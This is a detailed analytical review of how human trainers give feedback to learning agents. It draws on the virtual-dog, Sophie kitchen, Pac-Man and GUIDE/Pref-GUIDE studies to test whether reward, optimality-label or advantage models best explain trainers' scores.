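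Researchers could keep much of the realism of live learning and still compare trainers fairly by recording one person's learner and having other people score the recording, much as Knox and colleagues paired trainers in their second Tetris experiment. They could also make better use of the learner's exact probability of taking each step at the moment a trainer scores it, which they can look up because the live learners in these studies are programs. Ho and colleagues instead used the day of training and the type of learner in their analysis, so it can't show whether a trainer's praise for a step fell as her own learner became more likely to take it.

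## What silence means and how trainers differ

When trainers are free to say nothing, as the chat room's users were, many actions get no feedback. Silence after a good action could reflect diminishing returns, tiredness or boredom, but it could also reflect a trainer's fixed habit of commenting only on mistakes.

Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015) studied and modeled such habits in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*. Their model treats feedback as independent of the agent's current policy, although the team included MacGlashan and Littman, who published the experiment with bad, alright and good dogs two years later.

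### Four kinds of trainer

The trainers taught a virtual dog to keep rats out of a field. Every two seconds a rat appeared at one of twelve points around the edge, and the dog ran from the center toward one of the four sides. If it chose the rat's side, the rat fled. The trainer could reward the dog, punish it or do nothing, but could not vary the size of a reward or punishment. The dog's choice did not affect where the next rat appeared, so each situation had one right move and no later consequences. Trainers ended a session when they thought the dog had learned the task or never would.

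The trainers in the first two studies were volunteers from a university and two online dog-training communities. Loftin and colleagues sorted each session by whether the trainer responded to more than half of the right moves and whether the trainer responded to more than half of the wrong ones. They later repeated the task with paid workers on Mechanical Turk, some of whom trained a robot, a snake or an arrow instead of a dog.

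| What the trainer usually did | Volunteers (227 sessions) | Paid workers (519 sessions) |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded right moves, ignored wrong ones | 125 (55%) | 59 (11%) |
| Rewarded right moves, punished wrong ones | 93 (41%) | 446 (86%) |
| Ignored right moves, punished wrong ones | 6 (3%) | 4 (1%) |
| Rarely responded to either | 3 (1%) | 10 (2%) |

These are counts of sessions. *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* (Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues) lists the 227 as participants, but only about a hundred volunteers finished a session, so many of them must be counted more than once.

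Very few trainers in either group relied mainly on punishment. The groups differed widely in how often trainers ignored mistakes, and experience with real dogs probably explains some of the gap. Many dog trainers learn to reward good behavior and ignore the rest, and in the first volunteer study, people with more dog-training experience were more likely to do this (p < 0.05). The workers also earned a bonus if the agent got 90 percent of situations right, which gave them a reason to give it as much information as possible. Loftin and colleagues left out workers' sessions in which the agent ended up less than half correct, which may have removed some of the trainers who gave less feedback.

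Changing the agent's appearance did not significantly change the mix of strategies, either between the dog and the robot (p > 0.21) or between the snake and the arrow (p = 0.10). In five smaller studies the researchers raised the bonus, displayed how much of the task the dog had learned, or had the dog cry out when punished. With the crying dog, 24 percent of sessions were mostly reward, compared with 10 to 14 percent for a silent dog. Loftin and colleagues conclude that such conditions did influence people's strategies, but their tests found no significant differences (p = 0.25 and p = 0.35), so the evidence that the crying dog had an effect is weak at best.

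### Trainers who changed their approach

Loftin and colleagues also split each volunteer session at its midpoint and classified the halves separately. The trainer's strategy stayed the same in 198 of the 227 sessions. The most common change was from ignoring mistakes to punishing them, which happened in 12 of the 126 sessions that began with mostly reward. In *Learning Something from Nothing*, Loftin, Peng and colleagues report that in the first study this change often accompanied an improvement in the dog's performance, and suggest that trainers were trying to preserve a behavior the dog had already learned.

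That would fit the advantage model, but 6 of the 90 sessions that began with both reward and punishment changed in the opposite direction. If trainers near the halfway line were crossing it at random, a split at least as lopsided as 12 to 6 would happen about one time in four.

The same counts allow a rough test of diminishing returns. An advantage trainer with a well-trained dog should stop responding to its routine good moves and punish its occasional mistakes, so many sessions should have ended in the "ignored right moves" row of the table. In 216 sessions the trainer began by responding to most right moves, and in only 5 of them did she respond to fewer than half in the second half of the session. The test is coarse because it would miss a trainer who went from praising every right move to praising six in ten. Many of the dogs also never mastered the task, so their good moves had less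 chance to become routine. But if praise for familiar good moves had largely disappeared, the drop should have appeared in more than 5 sessions.

Some trainers described adjusting to the dog's progress. One rewarded every right move at first and, as the dog got better, "implemented random reward for correct responses" while still ignoring mistakes. Another punished mistakes only once the dog had learned, writing, "I allowed for mistakes in the beginning because the dog was 'new'". This second trainer's punishment matches the advantage model, but the praise contradicts it, because the trainer gave more reward for each success as training went on, up to five presses at a time.

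### What a single silence implies

The model that Loftin and colleagues propose has three steps:

1. The trainer decides whether the action was the right one, and gets this wrong with probability ε.
2. If she thinks it was right, she rewards it, except that with probability μ⁺ she says nothing.
3. If she thinks it was wrong, she punishes it, except that with probability μ⁻ she says nothing.

A trainer can be silent after a right action because she recognized it and withheld the reward, or because she mistook it for a wrong one and withheld the punishment. The probability of silence after a right action is therefore

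(1 − ε)μ⁺ + εμ⁻,

and after a wrong action it is

εμ⁺ + (1 − ε)μ⁻.

This model extends the optimality-label model with the trainer's tendency to give feedback or stay silent. Advise, the algorithm by Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), learns nothing from silence about what the trainer wants.

Suppose the dog has never met a rat from this side, so each of its four moves has a 25 percent chance of being right. It picks one, and the trainer says nothing. Suppose also that she misjudges one move in twenty (ε = 0.05). If she usually withholds a kind of feedback, she withholds it with probability 0.9, and if she usually gives it, she withholds it with probability 0.1. Loftin and colleagues gave these values to some of their simulated trainers.

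| Trainer | Silence after a right move | Silence after a wrong move | Chance the move was right, given silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly rewards (μ⁺ = 0.1, μ⁻ = 0.9) | 0.14 | 0.86 | 5% |
| Does both (μ⁺ = 0.1, μ⁻ = 0.1) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 25% |
| Mostly punishes (μ⁺ = 0.9, μ⁻ = 0.1) | 0.86 | 0.14 | 67% |

Silence is nearly as strong a sign of a wrong move as explicit punishment when it comes from the trainer who mostly rewards. It is a mild sign of a right move when it comes from the trainer who mostly punishes, and a second silence after the same move would raise the chance that it was right to 93 percent. Explicit praise raises the chance to 86 percent for all three trainers, because in this model a trainer's habit affects only whether they give feedback.

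Real trainers' silences carried information. In the second volunteer study, where nearly all the volunteers had trained dogs, some dogs used a learning algorithm that ignored silence, and others used one that inferred the trainer's habit from her record and interpreted her silences accordingly. The dogs that ignored silence learned the right move for all twelve situations in 23 percent of sessions, compared with 50 percent for the others (p < 0.01). The algorithms were otherwise built on the same model, so the improvement most likely came from trainers being silent more often after wrong moves than after right ones.

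### A fixed habit can look like fading praise

None of the three probabilities in the model depends on what the dog usually does. A trainer with a fixed habit can still give feedback that looks policy-dependent. The trainer who mostly punishes responds to 14 percent of right moves and 86 percent of wrong ones. If the dog goes from being right 25 percent of the time to 95 percent, her overall response rate falls from 68 percent to about 18 percent, even though she judges each move the same way as before.

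The trainer who mostly rewards shows the opposite trend, rising from 32 percent of moves to 82 percent. Simulations by Loftin and colleagues, in which a learner had to identify the right goal and obstacles on a 15-by-15 grid, showed the same asymmetry. The learner needed about 76 steps to identify the target with a punishing trainer and 69 with a rewarding one, but the punisher gave explicit feedback only 15 times, compared with 54 for the rewarder.

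Only 10 of 746 sessions involved pure punishers, too few to explain tapering in general. Milder versions of the habit may be common, though, because a trainer who responds to 95 percent of mistakes and 55 percent of right moves still counts as both rewarding and punishing. She would respond to 85 percent of moves when the dog is right a quarter of the time, and to 57 percent when it is right 95 percent of the time. A decline of that size in button presses is therefore poor evidence that the trainer's standards have changed.

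Counting praise per right move removes this problem for a single trainer with a fixed habit, because her rate of praise for right moves stays constant. It may not remove it for a group whose members can leave. For example, ten trainers who mostly reward and ten who mostly punish might together praise about 48 percent of right moves at first. If the rewarders' dogs learn sooner and the rewarders go home, the rate among the remaining trainers falls below 10 percent, although no one's habits have changed. This could distort averages over the people still training, both here and in the week-long Tetris study.

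A fixed habit of staying silent can't explain everything the dog experiments found. Ho and colleagues' trainers had to score every step, and the same people stayed to the end, yet their praise for the same three steps declined. Most of MacGlashan and colleagues' trainers praised a step after bad walks and scolded the same step after alright ones. No choice of μ⁺ and μ⁻ can produce that result, because the habit never turns a reward into a punishment.

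### How often the labels are right

Each situation in the rat task had one right move, so Loftin and colleagues could measure how often trainers mislabeled a move. They counted only explicit feedback, since a silent trainer's opinion is unknown. The average error rate was 8.5 percent among the volunteers and 3.4 percent in the first Mechanical Turk study. Some of these errors were accidental. One trainer reported "hitting the wrong buttons" at first, and another said the rewards and punishments came at the wrong moment.

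So people label moves correctly more than nine times in ten when the right move is obvious. We can't infer much from this about harder tasks or policy dependence. When the rat is on the left, a move is either right or wrong, so trainers had no chance to praise a move that was merely an improvement. This model would record such praise as an error.

Correct play is less clear-cut in Pac-Man, since a player can often win in several ways. In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015) showed 26 volunteers videos of the game and asked them to press one key for a correct action and another for a bad one. The researchers had played the games themselves, so everyone judged the same moves and nobody's feedback changed what happened next. On average, volunteers were silent 30 percent of the time, which is a useful baseline because no learner was improving in a way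 that could explain the silence.

Cederborg and colleagues assumed that each of these labels was correct with probability 0.7, rather than measuring accuracy directly, and tested how much the labels helped a learning program over 1,000 games. They compared people with a simulated teacher that knew one winning strategy and labeled every departure from it bad.

| Source of the labels | Average score, smaller board | Average score, larger board |
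|---|---|---|
| None | 426 | 354 |
| Simulated teacher with one winning strategy | 444 | 372 |
| People, no instruction about silence | 462 | 413 |
| People told that silence means "good" | 447 | 371 |
| People told that silence means "bad" | 459 | 410 |

People's labels were more useful than the simulated teacher's on both boards, which the researchers had not expected. They found that the simulated teacher marked moves as wrong that would also have won, and suggest that people approve of any strategy that works. The optimality-label model allows both kinds of labeling, because "the right action" can mean the action on one chosen route or an action on any winning route. A trainer who approves actions on any winning route will look inaccurate to a researcher who checks her labels against a single best policy.

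The instructions also mattered, much as they did in Knox and colleagues' Tetris experiments. People told that silence would count as "good" lost most or all of their advantage over the simulated teacher, while people told it would count as "bad" did almost as well as before. Tiredness could have lowered the scores, because everyone received these instructions after already judging the same moves once, in mirror image, but it should have lowered them for both groups.

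Cederborg and colleagues then varied how the learner interpreted silence. It learned best when it counted silence as "good", even with people who had been told that silence would mean "bad". In the rat task, silence from most volunteers was a bad sign. The results may differ because the filmed moves were mostly sensible. Even without any human judgment, the learner did significantly better when the researchers labeled every filmed move "good" than when they labeled every move "bad".

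Invented numbers show how both results can hold. Suppose nine in ten filmed moves are good, and a viewer is silent after 30 percent of the good moves and 60 percent of the bad ones. Her silence is then evidence against a move, since it lowers the chance that the move was good from 90 to 82 percent. But a learner that has to count her silence as either "good" or "bad" will still be right far more often with "good". The best reading of silence therefore depends on how well the agent is playing as well as on the trainer's habits, and the experiment can't show which of these made "good" the better reading. Cederborg and colleagues say they would need tasks with a different balance of good and bad moves to settle it.

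### Two equally short routes

*Policy Shaping in Domains with Multiple Optimal Policies* (Sahni, Harrison and colleagues, 2016) tested the guess that people approve of every winning strategy. Ten graduate students gave positive or negative feedback to an agent on two small grids, each with two equally good routes to the goal, and were then asked whether they preferred one route. On one grid the routes looked alike, and nobody had a preference. On the other, one route ran along a row of pits. Six of the ten said they preferred the safer route, usually because the agent was less likely to fall in, and four had no preference.

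With ten people, the true share who prefer the safe route could be anywhere from about a quarter to nearly nine tenths. The preference also comes from an interview, and Sahni and colleagues don't report whether people scored the two routes differently.

If the preference for the safe route is real, it could come from a fixed standard, since some people may simply like caution, or from a judgment about the learner. Both routes are equally good for an agent that never slips, but the risky one is worse for an agent that still takes random steps. Suppose reaching the goal is worth 10, falling into a pit is worth −10, and the agent falls in one time in five on the risky route. That route is then worth 6 and the safe one 10. Once the agent stops slipping, both are worth 10, so a trainer who values an action by what this agent is likely to do next should lose her preference, while one who just likes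 caution should keep it. Sahni and colleagues did not vary how reliable the agent was, so their interviews fit either explanation.

The researchers also simulated an "adaptive" teacher, which is more likely to praise a correct action if the agent has tried it before. This feedback is policy-dependent, but in the opposite direction from diminishing returns. The researchers thought human teachers might do this to encourage what the agent already does well, but they did not test whether people do.

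### Praise for what comes next

All three models assume that a score refers to something the agent has just done. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal found in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (2006) that many people also used scores to direct the agent's next move. Eighteen people taught Sophie, a simulated robot in a kitchen, to bake a cake. They could drag the mouse to send any score from −1 to +1 at any time, and they could click on an object first to make the score about that object. The instructions described the scores as feedback.

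Eight of the eighteen people gave fewer than half of their object scores to the object Sophie had last used. Fifteen people rewarded an empty bowl or an empty baking tray on the shelf while Sophie stood facing it. Because an empty bowl on the shelf is not an achievement, Thomaz and colleagues reason that these people were telling her to pick the object up. Several said so in interviews.

A researcher who credits such praise to Sophie's previous action will get the trainer's opinion wrong and could also find a false trend. Many people stopped scoring objects later in training, when they noticed that the program treated these scores like any others. The praise wrongly credited to earlier actions would therefore decline during training for reasons unrelated to how habitual those actions had become.

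The total number of scores per action, however, rose over the first three quarters of training, although Thomaz and colleagues had expected people to tire of the task and respond less. By the third quarter, many people were giving about one score per action or more. In interviews, people said they gave more feedback once they realized it was helping Sophie learn. The advantage model would allow an early increase, but the trainers attributed the increase to feedback working, not to how each action compared with Sophie's usual behavior.

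Their scores were also mostly positive, at 69.8 percent, like those of the Tetris trainers. Most people gave mostly positive scores even in the first quarter of training, when Sophie was still getting most things wrong. Trainers who labeled each action right or wrong should mostly have said "wrong" at that stage. Some of the extra praise may be guidance, and some may be encouragement, since a number of people said they thought Sophie would learn better from positive feedback. Thomaz and colleagues also suggest that, because Sophie did not visibly react to negative scores, people may have concluded that she was ignoring them and stopped giving them. They planned to test this by having her undo an action, such as putting down what she had just picked up, whenever a trainer scored it negatively.

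## Fifty people scoring game-playing agents in real time

In the rat and kitchen tasks, trainers gave feedback when they chose to, and researchers had to interpret the gaps. *GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024) recorded feedback continuously. Fifty adults watched an agent play a game and rated how well it was doing by positioning the mouse over a window. The mouse position gave a score from −1 to 1 at every step, whether or not the trainer had just formed an opinion. The trainers knew nothing about the games or the learning algorithm beforehand and were told only to assess the agent's performance.

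In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) later split the recordings into clips, each containing three consecutive images, the agent's actions and one score. Ten clips cover five seconds, so a trainer produced about 120 scores a minute. Over a session, each trainer gave far more scores than a trainer did in the live-dog experiments.

| | Bowling | Find Treasure | Hide and Seek |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent does | Chooses where to start the ball, and when and which way to steer it | Searches a maze, seeing only the parts it has explored | Chases a fleeing opponent through a maze |
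| The game's own reward | Pins knocked down | +10 for the treasure, −1 per step | +10 for a catch, −1 per step |
| Minutes of scoring | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Scores per trainer (approximate) | 600 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Tests of the agent's skill | Every minute, on one game | Every two minutes, on 100 attempts | Every two minutes, on 100 attempts |

(The minutes are those Ji and Chen give. Zhang and colleagues describe ten minutes of feedback without making an exception for Bowling.)

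The agents learned from images of the game, and the algorithm added each human score to the game's own reward. The scores helped in the two maze games, where agents trained with them reached success rates up to 30 percent higher than agents that learned from the game's reward alone. In Bowling, every method did about equally well.

Zhang and colleagues also wanted training to continue after the trainer left, so they trained a neural network to predict the trainer's score from what the agent saw and did. This amounts to the fixed-reward model. But they write that people's criteria "often evolve during training". If so, the network was fitted to a fixed rule that the trainers did not follow.

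### Similar clips, different scores

Ji and Chen hypothesized that people reward an agent early on for trying things, such as wandering around the maze, but later expect it to head for the goal and give the same wandering lower scores.

To check, Ji and Chen needed a way to tell when two clips showed similar behavior, so they ran the images through DINO, a neural network that other researchers had trained to turn pictures into lists of numbers, with similar pictures getting similar lists. They then used t-SNE, which places such lists on a two-dimensional map while trying to keep neighbors together, and colored each point by its score. If trainers followed a fixed rule, and the lists captured the features that rule depended on, nearby points should have had similar colors. Ji and Chen made maps for all 50 trainers and found no clear match between position and color for most of them. For one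 trainer, they also compared eight clips from each game with similar-looking clips from at least 100 steps earlier or later. The similar-looking clips had received very different scores.

Ji and Chen take this as support for their hypothesis, but it supports only part of it. The maps show that a clip's appearance is a poor guide to its score. They don't show when a clip occurred or how well the agent was playing by then, so they can't show that the high scores came first. The similar-looking clips come from different times, but Ji and Chen don't report how often the earlier clip scored higher, which would be easy to count. If there were no trend, it should be about half the time. The maps also don't mark which clips show exploration, so the claim that exploration in particular loses favor is untested.

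That claim also goes further than the advantage model. Exploring is the best thing an agent can do until the treasure comes into view, so the advantage of exploring can fall to zero but not below. A trainer who punished exploring would be demanding more than the agent's usual behavior, as the steady group did in the experiment with bad, alright and good dogs, or objecting to how slowly the agent explored.

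### What else could scatter the scores

Reaction time is one likely source of the scatter. A trainer needs a moment to see what happened and move the mouse, so Zhang and colleagues matched each score to what the agent was doing two seconds earlier in Bowling and one second earlier in the maze games. They chose these delays by trying the games themselves, and they acknowledge that reaction time varies between people. They found that trainers' reflexes were related to how well their agents did in Hide and Seek, and suggest that scores from quicker trainers line up better with the agent's actions. If so, some of the slower trainers' scores were matched to the wrong clips.

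An error of one second can matter a lot in Find Treasure, where an attempt lasts at most 15 seconds. Suppose a trainer moves the mouse to 0.9 two seconds after the agent reaches the treasure. The recording would match that score to the agent's behavior one second after it got there, which may be the start of the next attempt. Clips from the start of an attempt look similar because the agent has explored almost nothing yet, so the map would put them close together, with scores that partly reflect how the previous attempt ended.

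Pictures that look alike are also only a rough sign of similar behavior. DINO was not built for these games, and two pictures of a maze can be nearly identical even when one agent is heading toward the treasure and the other away from it. A picture of a half-explored maze doesn't show whether the agent took three seconds to get that far or twelve, which matters to a trainer who wants the treasure found quickly. Flattening the lists onto a map loses more information, so some neighbors on the map may not be close matches even by DINO's measure.

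Scoring by mouse also means that when a trainer looks away from GUIDE's window, her last score stays in place and counts as her opinion of whatever the agent does next. In the rat task, a trainer who stopped watching stopped giving feedback. Fatigue would make these outdated scores more common as the session went on.

The trainers were also learning what good play looked like. Someone new to the bowling game may think four pins is a good roll until she sees the agent knock down nine. Because the agent's play raised her standard, this learning is hard to distinguish from policy dependence unless the agent gets worse again. A trainer who has learned what is possible should then keep her higher standard, while one who compares each roll with the agent's recent play should lower it.

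People also score inconsistently when no agent is learning from them as they watch. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight people rated recorded stretches of behavior, and the researchers trained agents on the ratings only afterward. The raters often scored stretches differently even when they had earned similar totals from the environment's own reward, which the paper attributes to preferences that this reward doesn't capture. Scattered scores alone are therefore weak evidence that people are adjusting to a learner's progress, although this isn't the comparison Ji and Chen made, since two stretches with the same total can look quite different.

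### Separating the explanations with the same recordings

A simple first step would be to compare the scores of similar clips at different distances in time. If scores differ as much for clips 30 seconds apart as for clips eight minutes apart, the cause is probably noise, delay or poor matching. If the differences grow with the gap, something is drifting. The clips should come from separate attempts, because two clips from the same few seconds will have similar scores if the mouse has barely moved.

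The next step would be to find out what the drift follows. For each trainer, a researcher could sort the clips into groups of near-identical ones and fit

score = g + b × (agent's recent success rate) + c × (minutes elapsed) + error,

where g is a separate constant for each group, which holds the clip fixed. Suppose a trainer gives a certain kind of clip 0.6 when the agent has been finding the treasure in 20 percent of attempts, and 0.2 when it has been finding it in 60 percent. If time has no effect of its own, b is −1. When the agent slumps to 40 percent, her score for that clip should go back up to 0.4. A trainer who is merely getting tired has no reason to raise it.

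| Why similar clips get different scores | Effect of recent success (b) | Effect of time (c) | Further check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trainer compares the agent with its usual play | Negative | None | Scores recover when the agent slumps |
| She is tired or bored | None | Scores drift toward the middle | Praise and criticism both weaken |
| She is learning what good play looks like | None | Scores fall at first, then level off | Scores don't recover in a slump |
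| The assumed reaction delay is wrong | None | None | Scatter shrinks with a delay fitted to each trainer |
| The clips aren't really alike | None | None | Scatter shrinks when clips also match in position and action |

Real results would be less tidy than the table. Success and time rise together in most sessions, so separating b from c depends on having agents that improve at different speeds or get worse. The constants remove the effect of a trainer who is generous throughout, but, as with the live dogs, the scores may have influenced the agent's success as well as being influenced by it.

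Zhang and colleagues tested each maze agent on 100 attempts, which estimates its success rate to within about five percentage points (one standard error), but only every two minutes. The trainer never saw those tests. She saw at least 40 attempts in ten minutes of Find Treasure, and the last ten are a noisy measure of the agent's skill but a good record of the evidence she had. Bowling's tests are noisier, since each is a single game of ten rolls. But three numbers describe each roll, so a researcher could match clips by what the agent did instead of how the picture looked.

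The advantage model also makes b harder to interpret, because an early step becomes more valuable as the agent's later steps improve. For exploring, this gain could cancel the effect of the rising baseline and leave b near zero even for a trainer who follows the model exactly. Clips from just before the agent reaches the treasure are therefore the easiest to interpret, because the value of those steps depends little on what the agent does later.

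Anyone could attempt this, because *Pref-GUIDE Dataset* (Ji, 2025) is a 31.2-gigabyte archive of training checkpoints under a license that permits reuse. Ji and Chen say their checkpoints include replay buffers, the stored experience from which an agent learns. If the buffers store the combined reward in order, a researcher could subtract the game's own reward to recover each human score. The result would still be a correlation, because the researcher would not have controlled what each trainer saw beforehand, as MacGlashan and colleagues did.

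### Comparing scores only within five seconds

The best evidence in *Pref-GUIDE* that something drifts comes from a remedy for it. Ji and Chen reasoned that a trainer's standard may change over ten minutes but is probably stable for five seconds. So they took each run of ten consecutive clips and compared every clip with every other, which makes 45 pairs. The clip with the higher score counted as preferred. If the two scores differed by less than 5 percent of the scale, or 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1, the pair counted as a tie. They then trained a reward model, a network that assigns each clip a number, to agree with these preferences. Under the model's formula, the probability that clip A beats clip B is

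e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)),

where r is the clip's number. Only differences in r matter, so the model never learns that a trainer's scores were high or low overall.

To see why this could help, suppose a trainer always thinks exploring is 0.7 better than standing around, but scores everything 0.7 lower at the end of the session than at the start.

| | Early score | Early clips | Late score | Late clips | Average of all scores |
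|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring | 0.6 | 1 | −0.1 | 9 | −0.03 |
| Standing around | −0.1 | 9 | −0.8 | 1 | −0.17 |

A network trained directly on the scores learns a gap of only 0.14, because she was strict during most of the exploring and lenient during most of the standing around. Comparisons within a five-second window give the full 0.7 in both periods. But the benefit is the same whether she became stricter because the agent improved or because she was bored and irritable.

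The method also doesn't correct for scores that exactly equal the advantage. Two clips a few seconds apart may show different situations, one with the treasure hidden and one with it in view. If the agent did its usual thing in each, a trainer scoring this way would give both clips about zero, and the comparison would record a tie even though the second situation is much better. The method does work when a trainer's standard shifts up or down across all situations at once. Such a shift could be a simpler kind of policy dependence, or it could be unrelated to the policy.

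After the human scoring ended, Ji and Chen tested the reward models by letting agents continue learning from them for 15 minutes in Bowling and 50 minutes in the maze games. They averaged every result over five runs. They compared the methods using learning curves and written descriptions, but did not state how large the differences were.

| Game | Five-second comparisons against direct regression, 15 selected trainers | The same, all 50 trainers |
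|---|---|---|
| Bowling | Better | No shortfall reported |
| Find Treasure | Better | Slightly worse |
| Hide and Seek | Better | No shortfall reported |

The 15 selected trainers scored highest on six short cognitive tests, such as clicking quickly when the screen changed color and mentally rotating shapes. Zhang and colleagues had reported that people who did well on the tests trained better agents, but the correlation they print is 7.522, and a correlation can't exceed 1.

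These results alone don't show that drift was the problem, because learning from comparisons also differs from regression in ignoring how a person uses the scale and in using each score up to 18 times. A further experiment with the 15 selected trainers gives better evidence. Ji and Chen kept the comparisons but dropped the five-second limit, so that clips from any part of the session could be paired, and the agents did noticeably worse. Random noise in the scores should hurt both versions about equally, and a wrong reaction delay should hurt the five-second version more, since a one-second error shifts a score by two clips out of ten. So the advantage of the short window is reasonable evidence that these trainers' scores were more comparable over seconds than over minutes, though the experiment doesn't show why. Dropping the tie margin also made the agents worse, which suggests that many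 small differences between scores are meaningless.

The result for all 50 trainers in Find Treasure suggests that drift was not the main defect in everyone's scores, because the short window should otherwise have helped everyone. For many of the other 35 people, score differences within five seconds may have been mostly noise. If so, ignoring the general level of their scores discarded the more useful part.

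Ji and Chen got their best overall results by having the 50 reward models vote on each pair of clips. In both maze games, agents trained on the votes did better than agents trained with an expert-designed reward. The example votes in Find Treasure fit a fixed standard quite well. The vote favored an agent that explored over one that stalled near the start, and an agent that moved toward a visible treasure over one that moved away. It favored neither of two agents that explored equally. Each model had learned from its trainer's whole session, so if any trainers turned against exploration late in the session, the change was too weak or too rare to reverse the vote in these examples.

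### Other recordings since 2024

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* calls human feedback the clearest example of a training signal that changes through interaction with the learner. Researchers could in principle use several recent data sets to test this in real time, but most come from projects that studied other questions.

*CREW* (2024) describes the software platform on which the GUIDE games run. In its study, 50 people guided agents through three games for about 30 minutes by clicking a positive or a negative button. The games, the number of people and the $20 payment match those in GUIDE, so the two studies may have used the same people. Trainers were told that positive "means it's doing well", but not whether that meant well for a beginner or well compared with a minute ago. Comparing button and mouse scores for the same games would be useful,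 because the mouse produces a score even when it hasn't moved, while a trainer has to decide to click a button.

*Prosody as a Teaching Signal for Agent Learning* (2024) used recordings of people giving spoken feedback to an agent. The agent learned afterward from the recorded actions and comments and did not choose its own actions, so the recordings can't show how people respond when their feedback changes a learner. To account for delay, the study spread each comment over several recent actions based on how likely the person was to have meant each one, which is more careful than using a fixed shift.

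*Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (2025) studied how a robot's appearance relates to people's bias toward positive feedback. If people give an appealing robot extra praise, then a trainer's score partly reflects the robot's appearance rather than its actions or habits.

A brief search found no analysis from 2024 to 2026 that held the behavior fixed and tested whether real-time scores change with the agent's skill, though it may have missed one.

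## How well reward, advantage and optimality-label models fit the recorded feedback

The virtual-dog experiments remain the best test of the three models because the studies in which people scored video games did not control what each trainer had seen beforehand. The table compares the exact version of each model with what trainers did in the experiments by Ho and colleagues and MacGlashan and colleagues. A model "fits" if it predicts the direction or sign of the result.

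| What trainers did | Fixed reward | Optimality label | Advantage over current policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored the same middling step higher after bad walks than after better ones | Fails | Fails | Fits |
| Gave less praise for a right step as it became routine | Fails | Fails | Fits |
| Still praised right steps after seven perfect days | Fits | Fits | Fails |
| Scolded a dog that was steadily middling | Fits | Fits | Fails |
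| Scolded a good dog that slipped to a middling route | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Punished a slip more harshly the better the dog's record (unknown) | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Praised permitted steps that led nowhere | Fits | Fails | Fails |

### The reasons for the verdicts

The strongest evidence against the two policy-independent models, reward and optimality-label, is that MacGlashan and colleagues' trainers scored the same step differently after the dog had taken different earlier walks. Both models would get those scores wrong even if the trainers were reacting to the contrast with the earlier walks and not comparing the step with the dog's habits.

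Praise for right steps also fell in all five of Ho and colleagues' experiments where trainers followed one learner over several days. This is weaker evidence against the reward and optimality-label models, because a trainer who kept a fixed standard but got bored would also praise less. The advantage model predicts the fall, but it doesn't explain why praise was still well above zero after a week of flawless walks.

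The scolding of the dog whose performance stayed middling also counts against the advantage model. The reward model can treat the scolding as a negative reward, and the optimality-label model can treat it as a "wrong" label.

All three models are consistent with trainers scolding a good dog when it takes a middling route, so that finding doesn't distinguish between them. It remains unclear whether trainers scold the same mistake more harshly after a better record, because MacGlashan and colleagues' groups were too small to tell. In Ho and colleagues' experiment, trainers watched the dog behave perfectly for either two or seven days before it entered the garden. The dog's policy was the same in both cases, so the advantage model predicts equal punishment unless the longer record changed what trainers believed.

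Many trainers praised a step toward the house and also the step that undid it. Of the three models, only the reward model accounts for this, by giving a fixed reward for any step onto the path. The optimality-label model doesn't, because walking away from the house is never right. The advantage model doesn't either, because when a dog has only two moves from a tile, they can't both be better than what it usually does there.

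The fixed-reward model has the most "fits" in the table, but they are weak evidence for it because it can assign any number to any action. It can match both the scolding for a permitted detour in one experiment and the praise for a permitted step back in another. These two results are compatible because MacGlashan and colleagues had asked for speed, but the trainers in the two experiments were different people. The model would have stronger support if numbers estimated from a trainer's early scores predicted her later ones.

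### A label plus a term for improvement

One way to repair the models is to add two of them together:

score = w × label + k × improvement.

The label is +1 for a right action and −1 for a wrong one. Improvement is the value of the action minus the value of what the dog usually did before. The numbers w and k set how much each part counts for a given trainer.

In the experiment by MacGlashan and colleagues, the label is −1 in all three groups, so the first term lowers every score by the same amount. The sum therefore fails in the same way as an advantage with a lowered zero point. For the degrading group, which had watched good walks first, it predicts a much harsher score than the trainers gave.

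The account fits better if trainers reward improvement but add no extra penalty for decline. A base score of about −15 for a wrong step and a bonus of about 24 after bad walks would match the three averages, given that the steady and degrading groups did not differ reliably. But this version has two adjustable numbers, chosen to match what are really only two distinguishable averages, so it needs a test on new data.

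In Ho and colleagues' yard experiment, an optimality label would keep praise for a correct step above zero indefinitely, as the trainers' scores suggest. The improvement bonus should disappear once the dog stops getting better, so praise should level off soon after the first perfect day, but the fitted line kept falling for another week. Boredom could explain the rest of the decline, as could trainers being slow to notice how good the dog had become.

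### An impression that lags behind the dog

A trainer can compare each step only with her impression of the dog. Suppose that impression, m, is her estimate of the chance that the dog takes the right step, and that after each day she updates it by

new m = old m + η × (share of right steps that day − old m).

The trainer closes a share η of the gap each day. Under the advantage model, her praise for a correct step is proportional to 1 − m. The table below applies this to the longer scripted experiment, in which the dog was perfect from day 5 to day 11. The trainer starts at m = 0, meaning she thinks the dog never gets the step right, and gives a correct step 1 point, which is the treats setting on Ho and colleagues' slider.

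| Trainer | Praise on day 5 | Praise on day 8 | Praise on day 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the dog's true policy | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Closes half the gap each day | 0.44 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Closes 30 percent | 0.64 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| Closes 10 percent | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| Line fitted to the real trainers | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.43 |

An advantage trainer can still give plenty of praise after seven perfect days, but only if her impression of the dog changes very slowly. A trainer who closes 30 percent of the gap between her impression and the dog's actual performance each day has almost stopped praising by then. One who closes 10 percent gives scores close to the real ones, but after the perfect week she still expects the dog to make a mistake about four times in ten.

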